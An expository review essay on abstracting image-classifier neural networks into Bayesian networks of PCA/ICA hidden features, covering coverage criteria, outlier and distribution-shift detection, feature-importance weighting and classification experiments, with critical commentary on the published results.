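# Abstracting neural networks into Bayesian networks of hidden features: the work of Xiaowei Huang and colleagues

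## Why test a neural network by its hidden features

In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to summarise a trained neural network and a dataset as a small Bayesian network, which is a graph of random variables with a table of probabilities for each. They intended this summary, or "BN abstraction", to help people reason about how the neural network treats its inputs and to warn them when the inputs met in use stop resembling the training data. It should also show which learned behaviours a set of tests does not cover, so that a program can generate the missing tests. Most of their experiments concern this last use.

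Xiaowei Huang and Sven Schewe worked on the Bayesian network abstraction at the University of Liverpool, with Nicolas Berthier as postdoctoral researcher and Amany Alshareef as Huang's doctoral student. James Sharp joined from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a British government research body. The project produced the 2021 paper, which seems to have stayed a preprint; two workshop papers, from 2022 and 2023, on weighing the features by importance; and Alshareef's doctoral thesis, *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction* (2023).

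### Neurons, features and a very small Bayesian network

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each possible label. The hidden layers are between the input and the output, and each is made of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant, and usually replaces a negative result with zero. Berthier and colleagues' main example is a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images. It has 5,408 neurons in its first hidden layer, 42 in the next, and ten outputs, one per digit. Although the network is small by current standards, its hidden layers produce 5,450 numbers for every image.

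The toy network classifies about 98% of its validation images correctly. That figure doesn't measure a weakness of neural networks in general, which is that a slight change to a correctly classified image can change its label even though a person still sees the same digit. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and people who test neural networks mostly treat such examples as the counterpart of bugs. They have few alternatives, because nobody can specify what makes a set of pixels a 7, while almost everyone agrees that two nearly identical images should get the same label.

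Many of those 5,450 numbers rise and fall together, so fewer numbers should be enough to describe each image. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a layer's values vary most across many images, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions reduces thousands of numbers per image to a handful. Independent component analysis (ICA) instead finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. It finds them all at once, and they need not be at right angles. Both methods are linear, meaning that each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. A hidden feature is a direction that such a method finds in a hidden layer.

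Now take one hidden feature A from the first hidden layer and one hidden feature B from the second, and call each value simply low or high. A Bayesian network for the pair has two nodes and an arrow from A to B. With invented numbers, its tables might look like this:

| Feature A | Probability of A | B low, given A | B high, given A |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| high | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

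The overall probability that B is high is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. We can also reason backwards to find that if B is high, A was high with probability 0.32 / 0.38, or about 0.84. (A "Bayesian neural network" is something else, a neural network whose weights are uncertain.) Testers are interested in the entries near zero because these mark combinations that the available images rarely produce. Berthier and colleagues use this observation to define measures of how thorough a test set is.

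### Coverage, from program code to neurons

Such measures have a long history in ordinary software. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. Edge coverage counts the jumps between statements, and path coverage counts whole routes through the program, which is far more demanding. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning behind all of these measures in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*. A test that reaches new code may expose a bug there, and fixing the bug improves the software.

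In 2017 DeepXplore, a testing system for neural networks, applied the idea to neurons instead of program statements. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input drives its output above a chosen threshold, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons covered. High coverage is very easy to achieve. With the threshold at 0.1 or 0.3, Yan and colleagues reached 100% with the original training data alone. DeepGauge, a stricter set of criteria from 2018, divides the range of values each neuron took during training into sections and requires the tests to reach every section. It also counts the neurons that at least one test pushes outside that range. Berthier and colleagues also look for values outside the training range, but they apply this to hidden features.

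Huang, Sharp and others had meanwhile started from a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation standards require for the most critical flight software. Suppose a program acts only if the landing gear is down and the speed is low. Under MC/DC, the tester must show that each condition can change the decision by itself, for example with two tests that differ only in the landing gear and lead to different decisions. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted this to neural networks by treating the neurons of one layer as conditions and a neuron of the next layer as the decision. One of their four criteria requires two inputs between which exactly one neuron in the condition layer switches on or off and the decision neuron switches too. The other three replace one or both of these switches with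 a sufficiently large change in value.

### DeepConcolic, and what its successors disliked about neurons

Once a criterion has identified what a test set is missing, a tester still has to find inputs that supply it. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, built the tool DeepConcolic for this. "Concolic" joins "concrete" and "symbolic". The tool runs the network on concrete inputs, then picks a requirement that no test meets yet and the existing test that comes closest to meeting it. A symbolic step computes a new input from that test, and the loop repeats. Finally, the tool checks the tests for adversarial examples. It combines the two methods because random inputs rarely hit a given target when there are thousands of pixels, and there are far too many possible patterns of active and inactive neurons to work through symbolically. Once a concrete input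 has fixed one pattern, the network behaves linearly, so the search becomes a linear programme, which minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Sun and colleagues also proved that checking a requirement against a finite test set takes polynomial time, whereas checking it against a whole region of inputs is NP-complete in the number of hidden neurons. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *DeepConcolic*, demonstrated a public version that also lets users investigate particular parts of a network.

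Berthier and colleagues had two complaints about this way of working, and the simpler one is scale. Analysing a network from the inside usually takes more computation the more neurons or weights it has. Most methods also handle inputs one at a time, so a large dataset adds more work. In the small digit reader, an MC/DC-style criterion that pairs every neuron of the first hidden layer with every neuron of the second has 5,408 × 42 = 227,136 pairs to cover. Using a handful of hidden features per layer instead would leave a few dozen pairs.

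The other complaint is that a single neuron has no clear meaning. On this view, neurons are only the smallest units a network is built from, and training improves features that are each spread over many neurons. The authors call the idea that "hidden features should be first-class citizens" the key hypothesis of deep learning. Many researchers would agree that networks learn such features, but this doesn't mean that PCA finds the right ones. PCA finds directions of large variation, with no guarantee that a person would recognise what varies or that the network relies on it for its answer. In calling their coverage measures "semantic", the authors assume that these directions reflect what the network has learned, and they acknowledge this assumption when they define the measures.

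### Does covering more neurons do any good?

By 2021 several independent groups had found that neuron coverage has little to do with the quality of a network. This was another reason to be dissatisfied with neuron coverage, though Berthier and colleagues do not use it to motivate their method.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) raised the doubt in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a short paper from Nanjing University. Such criteria divide the space of a network's behaviours very finely. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples almost everywhere in that space, but natural images only sparsely. A program that searches for adversarial examples will therefore raise coverage as it finds them, and the higher coverage is then credited with errors that the search found. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that, with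 natural images, Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in it. Li and colleagues described their experiments as preliminary.

A much larger study followed within months. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image classifiers from four families on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it on the results of each attack, which gave 100 networks and took more than 6,100 hours of GPU time. Then they compared eight coverage criteria with measures of robustness, including the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an input must move before its label can change. The rank correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score was between −0.16 and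 −0.29, on a scale from −1 for opposite orderings to +1 for identical ones, so networks with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. Only one criterion, which counts neurons driven above their training range, correlated positively with robustness, and it did so weakly and only on CIFAR-10.

In this comparison, Dong and colleagues ran the same standard test set through many networks, but a tester wants to know whether a better test set leads to a better version of one network. Their retraining results come closer to answering that. They compared the gain in coverage from the added adversarial examples with the gain in robustness after retraining, and found no correlation for any criterion, except a negative one for a single criterion on CIFAR-10.

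Yan and colleagues tested whether raising coverage makes a network more robust. Using eight networks and three datasets, they generated many adversarial examples and added the 250 that raised coverage most to the training data. They did this ten times, for 2,500 new images in all, and trained a new version of the network on each enlarged set. If neurons worked like program statements, each version should have been more robust than the last. Coverage rose, but robustness did not rise with it. The correlations between twelve coverage measures (five of them neuron coverage at different thresholds) and eleven quality measures all stayed between -0.4 and 0.4, and many were close to zero.

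They also compared coverage-guided generators with ordinary attacks that follow the network's gradient, the direction in which small pixel changes affect the output most. The generators usually made larger changes, which people could see. Retraining a network on examples from either method protected it against that method but left it open to the other. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication with more datasets and architectures, again found the gradient-based method better at uncovering defects.

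But Yan et al. (2020), a different group despite the shared surname, found that structural and non-structural coverage complement each other, and described situations where existing measures are useful in practice. Non-structural measures include "surprise", which is how far the network's internal values on a test input are from those on the training data.

The most recent overview, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), reviews 89 papers and counts 19 empirical studies. Guo and colleagues conclude that structural coverage correlates only weakly with robustness and fairness, and that raising it does not necessarily uncover more errors. The latest study they discuss, by Zhou and colleagues (2025), finds correlations between some coverage measures and errors, but these do not hold when the test set size or the dataset changes. Guo and colleagues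 want future criteria to build on explanation methods and "semantic abstractions" of what a network has learned.

That is close to what Berthier and colleagues proposed four years earlier, although the survey's table of criteria for feed-forward networks omits their measures. The survey is not evidence for these measures, because the studies behind it show that counting neurons works badly, and a measure that counts ranges of hidden features also counts internal states. Finding out whether it correlates better with robustness would require the same kind of experiment that Dong, Yan and their colleagues ran on neurons.

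## How the Bayesian network is built and what can be proved about it

Any measure that counts ranges of hidden features depends on which features and ranges someone chose. Berthier and colleagues leave most of these choices to the user, so one neural network has many possible Bayesian network abstractions. The choices also affect the meaning of a positive probability or a coverage of 100%.

### From a layer's values to intervals

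The user picks some layers, runs the training images through the network, and records each neuron's value in those layers before the activation function replaces negative values with zero. In the digit reader, the 42-neuron layer gives a list of 42 numbers for each image. PCA or ICA then turns each list into a few feature values.

Alshareef describes how the program computes PCA and ICA features. For PCA, it rescales each neuron's values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then computes the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of neurons varies together, and keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions along which the values vary most. For ICA, it rescales the data so that different directions have zero covariance, then looks for directions along which the values look least like a bell curve. Mixtures of independent quantities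 tend towards a bell curve, so a clearly different shape suggests a single source. The tool also offers a non-linear form of PCA, but Berthier and colleagues concentrate on linear features because their test generator needs linear constraints.

Feature values are continuous, but a probability table needs a finite number of cases, so the user has to cut each feature's range into intervals. The user can divide the range between the smallest and largest training values into k intervals of equal width, or choose k intervals that each hold about the same number of training images. A third option is to base the cuts on an estimate of the values' density. The program puts a small bell curve on every observed value, adds up the curves, and cuts where the total crosses a chosen minimum or has a prominent dip above that minimum. Such a cut tends to separate two clusters of images. None of the three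 methods uses the images' labels.

If the k intervals are chosen to hold equal numbers of training examples, each has a probability of about 1/k on the training data, so the table of a single feature carries no information about that data. If the intervals have equal widths, the outermost ones may contain only a few unusual images.

The user can also add the two extended intervals, one below all the training values and one above them, where Berthier and colleagues expect unusual behaviour. No training image falls into these intervals, so with five ordinary intervals and two extended ones, the training data covers at most 5/7 of the intervals, or 71%. Without the extended intervals, the outermost ordinary ones have to stretch to infinity, because every possible value needs an interval. An extremely large value then falls into the same interval as a normal value near the edge of the training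 range.

### Assumed links and counted tables

Each feature becomes a node of the Bayesian network, and its intervals are the node's possible values. An arrow runs from every feature of one chosen layer to every feature of the next chosen layer. Each node has a probability table, which the program fills by counting images. For a feature in the first chosen layer, the table gives the share of images in each interval. For a feature in a later layer, the table gives these shares separately for the images that produce each combination of parent intervals.

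Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images put the first parent feature in its low interval and the second in its high interval, and that 150 of those 200 put the child feature in its low interval. The entry is 150/200 = 0.75. If no image puts the first parent in its high interval and the second in its low interval, the formula gives 0/0 and that row is undefined.

The neural network itself is deterministic. In the digit reader, the 5,408 values of one layer determine the 42 values of the next. The Bayesian network uses probabilities because its few intervals leave out nearly all of that information, so images whose values fall in the same parent intervals can fall in different child intervals. The table therefore describes the dataset as well as the network, and a different set of images would produce different probabilities for the same nodes and arrows.

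The order of the layers alone decides where the arrows go, and no step checks whether two linked features actually depend on each other. A superfluous arrow does little harm, since the rows for the different values of that parent come out about equal. Leaving out an arrow involves a stronger assumption. Schreiber explains in *BayesianNetwork.pyx*, part of the software library that DeepConcolic uses for its Bayesian networks, that a missing arrow represents a conditional independence. Features of the same layer have no arrows between them, so the model treats them as independent of each other once the intervals of the preceding layer's features are known. In the first chosen layer, it treats them as independent without any such condition.

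Neither PCA nor ICA guarantees this. PCA makes the feature values uncorrelated over the training data, but uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, if a number is drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, it is uncorrelated with its square, even though it determines the square exactly. ICA aims for full independence over the whole dataset, but even if it succeeds, two features may still be related among images whose parent features fall in the same intervals. The neural network can also pass information between layers along directions that the user did not keep. If two child features both use this information, they will be related in a way that the Bayesian network cannot represent.

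Berthier and colleagues call the arrows "causal", and Alshareef keeps the word. The direction of the arrows is justified, because the network computes each layer from the one before and influence cannot run backwards. But the probabilities attached to them are only frequencies. If a round stroke in the image raises both feature A and feature B, then B will often be high when A is high, even if changing A alone would leave B unchanged. To measure the effect of A, someone would have to change A inside the network, hold the rest of that layer fixed and recompute what follows. The probability tables are filled by counting, without any such intervention, so "dependence" is a safer word than "causal".

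### How large the tables get

With p features per layer and m intervals per feature, the probability table for a node with parents has m^p rows, one for each combination of parent intervals. Each row has m entries, so the table has m^(p+1) entries.

| Features per layer (p) | Intervals per feature (m) | Parent combinations | Entries per table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 125 | 625 |
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
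| 4 | 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

MNIST has 60,000 training images, so at least 40,000 of the parent combinations in the last line of the table would have no image. Even with far fewer combinations, many rows would be based on only a few images.

Berthier and colleagues present better scalability as a main advantage of their method, but concede that the tables grow exponentially with the number of features. With four features and ten intervals, the tables for a single layer would hold 400,000 entries, so the summary would be larger than the digit reader it summarises, which has 227,688 weights and constants. The size of the tables does not depend on the width of the layer, however, so with three features, a layer of a million neurons needs the same tables as a layer of 42.

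I think the abstraction helps by reducing the number of things to cover and simplifying calculations on the Bayesian network, as long as there are few features. Building the Bayesian network still requires running the whole dataset through the neural network, and the test generator still needs constraints for every neuron up to the layer it targets.

### What Lemma 1 guarantees

The paper's one formal result about the construction, Lemma 1, is that the Bayesian network assigns a positive probability to every input in the dataset used to fill its tables. Berthier and colleagues give no proof, but a short one is available.

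The Bayesian network gives a nonzero probability to each of the n images used to fill its tables. An image's probability is the product of one entry from each node's table. For a feature in the first chosen layer, the entry is the fraction of the n images that fall into the same interval as the image. This is at least 1/n because the image itself is counted. For a later feature, the entry is the fraction of images with the same parent intervals that also have the same child interval. The image is counted in both the numerator and the denominator, so the numerator is at least 1, the denominator is at most n, and the entry is again at least 1/n. With six nodes, the image's probability is therefore at least 1/n^6, which is tiny for a large dataset.

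This argument doesn't depend on using PCA to find the features or on training the network. The lemma would also hold for random directions in an untrained network, so it provides no evidence that the hidden features capture what the network has learned.

The lemma does not justify a further assumption by Berthier and colleagues, that an outlier for the Bayesian network is also an outlier for the neural network. They consider this reasonable because the inputs with positive probability include the whole dataset and usually others. But a model that gave every possible image a positive probability would also satisfy the lemma, and it would have no outliers. The lemma implies only that an image with probability zero was not in the dataset, which is true of almost every image the network will process in use.

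### Outliers and shifts

While the neural network is running, a monitor treats any input to which the Bayesian network assigns probability zero as an outlier. The neural network's answer for such an input may be unreliable. By Lemma 1, this rule never raises a false alarm on the data used to fill the tables. But the monitor has to judge new images, and for these the lemma rules out neither missed outliers nor false alarms.

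Strange images can go undetected because the Bayesian network uses only a few features. With three features from the 42-neuron layer, two images can have the same three values but differ greatly in the 39 remaining directions. If their other chosen features also match, they get the same probability. Without extended intervals, even an extreme value in a chosen direction doesn't trigger the rule by itself.

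Ordinary images can get probability zero. The extended intervals will seldom cause this. If a new image comes from the same source as 60,000 training images, the chance that a given feature takes it outside their range is only about 2 in 60,001. Unseen combinations are a bigger concern, since a table with 10,000 entries can have many that no training image reached. As the textbook section *Probabilistic Learning* explains, estimates based on counting can give a possible event a probability of zero. The usual remedy is to add a number, called a pseudocount, to each count. If every pseudocount were positive, the tables would have no zeros and the outlier rule would never flag anything, so someone would have to choose a threshold for "too improbable" instead. A threshold would also better fit the paper's description of outliers, which includes data that "hardly ever" occurred in training.

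Lemma 1 covers a finite list of images and gives no guarantee for the images between them. In neural network verification, "abstraction" often comes with a much stronger guarantee. Methods based on abstract interpretation take a region of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a given image of a 7, and compute a set that must contain every output the network can produce there. If every output in the set gives the label 7, the region contains no adversarial example. If the set is too large, the method may fail to prove something true, but it never proves anything false.

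The Bayesian network abstraction is closer to monitors such as the box abstraction of Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, which Berthier and colleagues cite. That method draws boxes around the values seen in training and raises an alarm when a new input falls outside them. The Bayesian network can also react to an unusual combination of features in successive layers, even when each value is normal by itself.

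Each image may look normal while the mix of images slowly changes. To detect such a distribution shift, Berthier and colleagues propose collecting images encountered in use, keeping the Bayesian network's nodes and arrows, and filling a second set of tables from the new images. A difference between the two sets may mean that the neural network is working in conditions unlike those of its training. They do not specify how to measure the difference or how large it must be to warrant action. Small samples also produce differences by chance. For example, in a row based on 25 images, an entry near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.1. Alshareef later tried several distance measures on deliberately altered data.

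### Three measures of coverage

For coverage, the features and intervals again come from the training data, but the test set fills the tables. A small threshold ε decides which probabilities are large enough to count. Berthier and colleagues define three measures:

- BFCov: for each feature, take the share of its intervals with a probability of at least ε, then average over all features.
- BFdCov: for each feature with parents, take the share of covered entries in its table, then average over those features. An entry is covered if its conditional probability is at least ε, or if the child's interval has an overall probability below ε.
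- BFxCov: BFCov multiplied by BFdCov.

A test set meets the criterion for BFCov or BFdCov only at 100%.

Because the threshold ε is a fraction of the tests, adding tests can make a covered interval uncovered. If ε is 1%, one test out of 50 is enough to cover an interval, since it is 2% of the tests. If 150 more tests are added and all fall elsewhere, that one test is only 0.5% of the total, and the interval is no longer covered. For coverage to have its ordinary meaning, that at least one test reaches the interval, ε must be no larger than one divided by the number of tests.

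The paper's worked example has three layers with two features each, and two intervals per feature, so there are six nodes. Every interval has a substantial probability, the lowest in the last layer being 0.275, and BFCov is therefore 1. Four nodes have parents. Each of their tables has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries. Both tables in the middle layer are fully covered, while each table in the last layer has one zero. This gives

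BFdCov = 1/4 × (2 × 8/8 + 2 × 7/8) = 15/16,

or about 94%, and BFxCov is 15/16 as well. The tests reach every interval of every feature but miss two combinations between the middle and last layers.

BFdCov counts the entries of a never-triggered interval as covered, because BFCov already penalises the test set for missing that interval and BFdCov is meant to register only missing dependences. This makes BFdCov misleading by itself, since a test set that triggers very few intervals has very few entries left to miss.

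A single test image makes this plain, and it also shows why the rows with 0/0 matter. In the same six-node network, one image triggers one interval per feature, so BFCov is 1/2. In each table with parents, four of the eight entries belong to the interval that the image did not trigger, and they count as covered. The image covers one more. The other three lie in rows whose parent combination never occurred. If the software enters zeros there, BFdCov is 5/8. If it spreads the probability evenly over the child's intervals, each of the three entries is 0.5 and BFdCov is 100%, from one image. Now add an image that triggers the opposite interval of every feature:

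| Tests | BFCov | BFdCov, zeros | BFdCov, even spread | BFxCov, zeros | BFxCov, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1 | 5/16 | 1/2 |
| Two opposite images | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

A second test that completes BFCov lowers the combined score from 5/16 to 1/4 with zeros, but raises it from 1/2 to 3/4 with an even spread.

The published definitions do not settle which version applies. The setup instructions for DeepConcolic, by Sun and colleagues, name the library pomegranate and explain how to save the fitted Bayesian network, but they don't mention unseen combinations. In a slightly later version of that library, Schreiber sets the pseudocount to zero by default and leaves separate code to fill each table. *Fitting the parameters of a Bayesian network* explains that users of bnlearn, a different package, get an even spread for rows with unseen combinations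 only if they ask for it. The 2021 experiments give a hint, because some runs reached full BFdCov without full BFCov. Berthier and colleagues explain that every conditional entry was above ε in those runs. An even spread would account for that, but so might having very few features and intervals.

The outlier rule depends on the same choice. Suppose a new image produces a combination of first-layer intervals that no training image produced, although each interval is common. The first-layer factors are all positive, because the model treats those features as independent. In the next layer's tables, the row for this combination has no training data behind it. The image is an outlier if that row contains zeros, but an even spread gives it a positive probability from that row, so the rule may miss the unfamiliar combination.

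Full BFdCov may also be impossible, because the network may be unable to produce some combinations of intervals from any image. Berthier and colleagues interpret every zero in a table as a missing example, including zeros for these combinations. If the parents' intervals completely determined the child's interval, each row would have one positive entry, and with ten intervals a test set that triggered them all could cover only 10% of the table. Berthier and colleagues regard BFdCov as the counterpart of MC/DC. However, MC/DC requires a tester to show that changing one condition changes the decision, whereas BFdCov is easiest to complete when the parent features have little effect on the child.

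## How well the Bayesian network represents the neural network

Lemma 1 does not show whether the Bayesian network captures anything about the trained neural network. Alshareef, Berthier, Schewe and Huang tested this experimentally by disturbing the Bayesian network's features one at a time, comparing its probabilities for clean and adversarial images, and using it to classify images.

### Shifting one feature at a time

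Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (2022), proposed a way to measure how important each hidden feature is. They run training images through the neural network, record which interval each feature falls in for every image, and look up each image's probability in the Bayesian network's tables. Then they pick one feature and move every image to a neighbouring interval of it, choosing at random if there are two, while leaving the other recorded intervals unchanged. They look up each image's new probability in the same tables. The feature's sensitivity is the distance between the old list of probabilities and the new one.

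In the invented two-feature network from the first section, an image that is low on both features has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Shifting feature A to high lowers this to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and shifting B instead lowers it to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

Alshareef and colleagues tried ten distance measures on an MNIST network, with two features from each of three layers. Two of the measures, L1 distance and correlation distance, are enough to show the difficulty. L1 distance adds up the absolute changes over all images, and correlation distance is one minus the correlation between the two lists. To turn distances into weights that sum to one, the 2022 paper uses the softmax formula, which raises e to the power of each distance and divides each result by their total. *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, published a year later by Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, instead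 divides each distance by the sum of the distances. The table below gives the published distances and the weights calculated from them.

| Feature | Correlation distance | L1 distance | Softmax, correlation | Softmax, L1 | Proportional, correlation | Proportional, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, first | 0.142 | 150 | 0.141 | 0.000 | 0.079 | 0.085 |
| Layer 1, second | 0.448 | 340 | 0.192 | 0.000 | 0.248 | 0.193 |
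| Layer 2, first | 0.332 | 325 | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Layer 2, second | 0.395 | 360 | 0.182 | 1.000 | 0.219 | 0.204 |
| Layer 3, first | 0.170 | 276 | 0.145 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 0.156 |
| Layer 3, second | 0.318 | 315 | 0.169 | 0.000 | 0.176 | 0.178 |

Six equal weights would be 0.167 each. With correlation distance, softmax weights stay close to that, although the largest distance is three times the smallest. With L1 distance, one feature gets everything except about two billionths. Mean squared error is another of the ten measures, and its values here are so small that softmax would give every feature 0.16667. Softmax responds to the differences between distances, so the result depends on the units. The proportional formula removes this problem, because multiplying all the distances by a constant leaves the weights unchanged. (Alshareef's thesis states the proportional formula,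 but its worked example still prints the softmax weights.)

The proportional formula doesn't specify which distance to use, and the choice changes which feature ranks highest. The second feature of layer 1 ranks highest with correlation distance, while the second feature of layer 2 ranks highest with L1 distance. The choice also affects how much the weights differ. For a larger MNIST network with nine features, where equal weights would be 0.111, Alshareef reports proportional weights from 0.080 to 0.154 with correlation distance, but only from 0.099 to 0.117 with L1 distance.

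Alshareef repeated the shifts 10, 20 and 30 times to check that the results did not depend on the random choice of neighbour, and got consistent distances. These repeats did not test how much the weights depend on the choice of features and intervals, which Alshareef and colleagues leave for further study.

A bigger problem is that the weights may not reflect each feature's role in the neural network's decisions. Alshareef and colleagues say that an importance value indicates this role, but they also concede that the Bayesian network at this stage has no link to those decisions. The calculation uses no labels. A feature gets a large weight if moving it to a neighbouring interval changes the probabilities a lot, even if the move has no effect on the neural network's answer. The weight also depends on the feature's position. In the six-feature network, shifting a layer 1 feature changes the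 entry read from its own table and from the tables of both layer 2 features, whereas shifting a layer 3 feature changes only one entry.

### A surprising zero

In a related experiment, Alshareef and colleagues shifted one feature's recorded intervals and recounted the images to fill new tables. They measured the mean squared difference between the old and new tables of every feature. Disturbing a layer 1 feature changed the layer 2 tables by about 0.008, and disturbing a layer 2 feature changed the layer 3 tables by 0.008 to 0.011. But disturbing a layer 1 feature did not change the layer 3 tables at all, which they called "surprising".

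The method could not have produced any other result. The experimenters altered the recorded values for layer 1, but the counts for a layer 3 table use only the recorded values for layers 2 and 3. They did not change any values inside the neural network or recompute the later layers. This also explains all 22 zeros among the 36 entries of their comparison.

Alshareef's thesis no longer calls the result surprising and attributes it to the "inherent structure" of the neural network, in which each layer receives input only from the one before. This explanation doesn't work either. In a real network, a change in layer 1 usually alters layer 2, which then alters layer 3, so layer 1 does influence layer 3 indirectly. The zeros come from how the effects were recorded, so they are not evidence that the Bayesian network has the right arrows.

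### Do adversarial images look different?

The next experiment does run the neural network. Alshareef and colleagues used an MNIST classifier with 99.38% accuracy and 312,202 trainable parameters, and a CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.00% accuracy and 890,410 trainable parameters. They took three features from each of three layers and filled the tables from 20,000 training images. They then attacked the validation images in six ways, producing 10,000 attacked images per attack for each classifier.

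Alshareef and colleagues measured the distance between the Bayesian network's probabilities for clean images and for images altered by each of four kinds of attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image in one step along the neural network's gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many steps, and they ran it with two different limits on the size of the change. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which they ran in two versions, also searches for a small change.

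The distances they highlight showed a shift for every attack except, in some settings, Carlini and Wagner's. This exception is plausible, since an attack that barely changes the image may not move many feature values into another interval. The choice of intervals affected the results more than the choice between PCA, ICA and a non-linear version of PCA, which all gave much the same results. With one of the distances on CIFAR-10, for example, the shift appeared when the features had five intervals of equal width. A user would therefore have to find suitable intervals before relying on the method, and the best ones could differ between datasets.

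Alshareef and colleagues conclude that the method can detect a distribution shift where it exists. Their appendix plots all ten distances, with confidence intervals from five runs, but only between clean and attacked images. It gives no false-alarm rates and no distances between two sets of clean images. Without such a baseline, we can't tell how large a distance must be to indicate an attack. Alshareef did compare two halves of the results, but only for the random interval shifts.

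The missing baseline matters a great deal because all ten distances compare the lists entry by entry. Each attacked image is made from one clean image, so the experiment presumably compares each attacked image with its own original. A monitor in use has no clean originals and would have to compare new images with unrelated old ones. Even without an attack, the lists for two unrelated sets of clean images would have a correlation of about zero, and so a correlation distance of about one. That is as large as the distance between attacked images and their originals when the attack removes all correlation between the two lists. A measure that ignores the order of the images, such as the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of probabilities, would suit a monitor better. Alshareef lists the Wasserstein distance as a candidate, but the 2022 plots don't include it.

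So the attacks change the probabilities that the Bayesian network assigns to particular images, which is some evidence that the chosen features respond to the attacks. Berthier and colleagues had proposed flagging images with probability zero, but the 2022 paper does not report how many attacked or clean images this rule would flag, so it is still unclear whether a monitor would detect the attacks.

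### Making the Bayesian network classify images

*Robust Bayesian Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) connects the features with labels by adding a node for the label to the Bayesian network. The node's table gives the share of training images with each label for every combination of parent intervals. To classify a new image, the program runs it through the neural network, finds its feature intervals and chooses the most probable label.

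In the simpler design, only the features of the last chosen layer are parents of the label node. Alshareef tested it with five intervals per feature on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each test set had 10,000 images. The last column shows accuracy after an FGSM attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1.

| Classifier | Clean images | After FGSM |
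|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neural network | 97.78% | 60.45% |
| MNIST, 3 features per layer | 82.91% | 56.70% |
| MNIST, 4 features per layer | 91.66% | 61.53% |
| MNIST, 5 features per layer | 97.67% | 63.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 89.03% | 45.13% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 features per layer | 71.49% | 44.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 features per layer | 78.16% | 46.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 5 features per layer | 87.98% | 47.89% |

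The results with five features are impressive. Dividing each feature into five intervals distinguishes only 3,125 cases, yet the accuracy is within about one percentage point of the neural network's on both datasets. This is the best evidence so far that directions of large variation can also be relevant to the answer, which PCA doesn't guarantee. A comparison with five random directions from the same layer would strengthen it.

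But the Bayesian network works from the neural network's hidden features rather than from pixels. By the last chosen layer, which is close to the output, the neural network has already done most of the classification. The arrows between features don't contribute either, because once the program knows the intervals of the label node's parents, nothing else in the Bayesian network can affect the prediction, as Alshareef notes in a passage on future work. The classifier is in effect a lookup table attached to a late layer, so we can learn little from its accuracy about the dependences between layers that BFdCov is supposed to measure.

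Similar accuracy doesn't establish Alshareef's claim that the classifier is a good approximator of the neural network, because the two can get different images wrong. On Fashion-MNIST, the neural network gets 10.97% of the test images wrong and the five-feature classifier 12.02%. They could therefore disagree on anywhere from 1.05% of the test set, if their mistakes coincide as far as possible, to 22.99%, if they never get the same image wrong. Moreover, the label node's table uses the true labels, so it represents what the images show rather than what the neural network answered. Filling the table with the neural network's answers, then counting how often the two agree on new images, would test the claim directly.

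In the other design, every feature is a parent of the label node. For this version, Alshareef used the larger MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers from the previous experiment. These are the results for the largest Bayesian network, with nine features and four intervals each:

| Classifier | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, neural network | 99.38% | 92.67% | 91.87% | 89.39% |
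| MNIST, Bayesian network | 93.08% | 84.51% | 87.32% | 87.60% |
| CIFAR-10, neural network | 81.04% | 22.02% | 19.80% | 22.95% |
| CIFAR-10, Bayesian network | 63.02% | 30.50% | 39.07% | 40.25% |

The label node now has 4^9 = 262,144 combinations of parent intervals. On MNIST, more than three quarters of these match no training image, and the thesis does not explain how the program labels a test image that matches one of them. Alshareef found anything larger too computationally demanding to run on an ordinary processor and recommends linking the label node to the last layer only.

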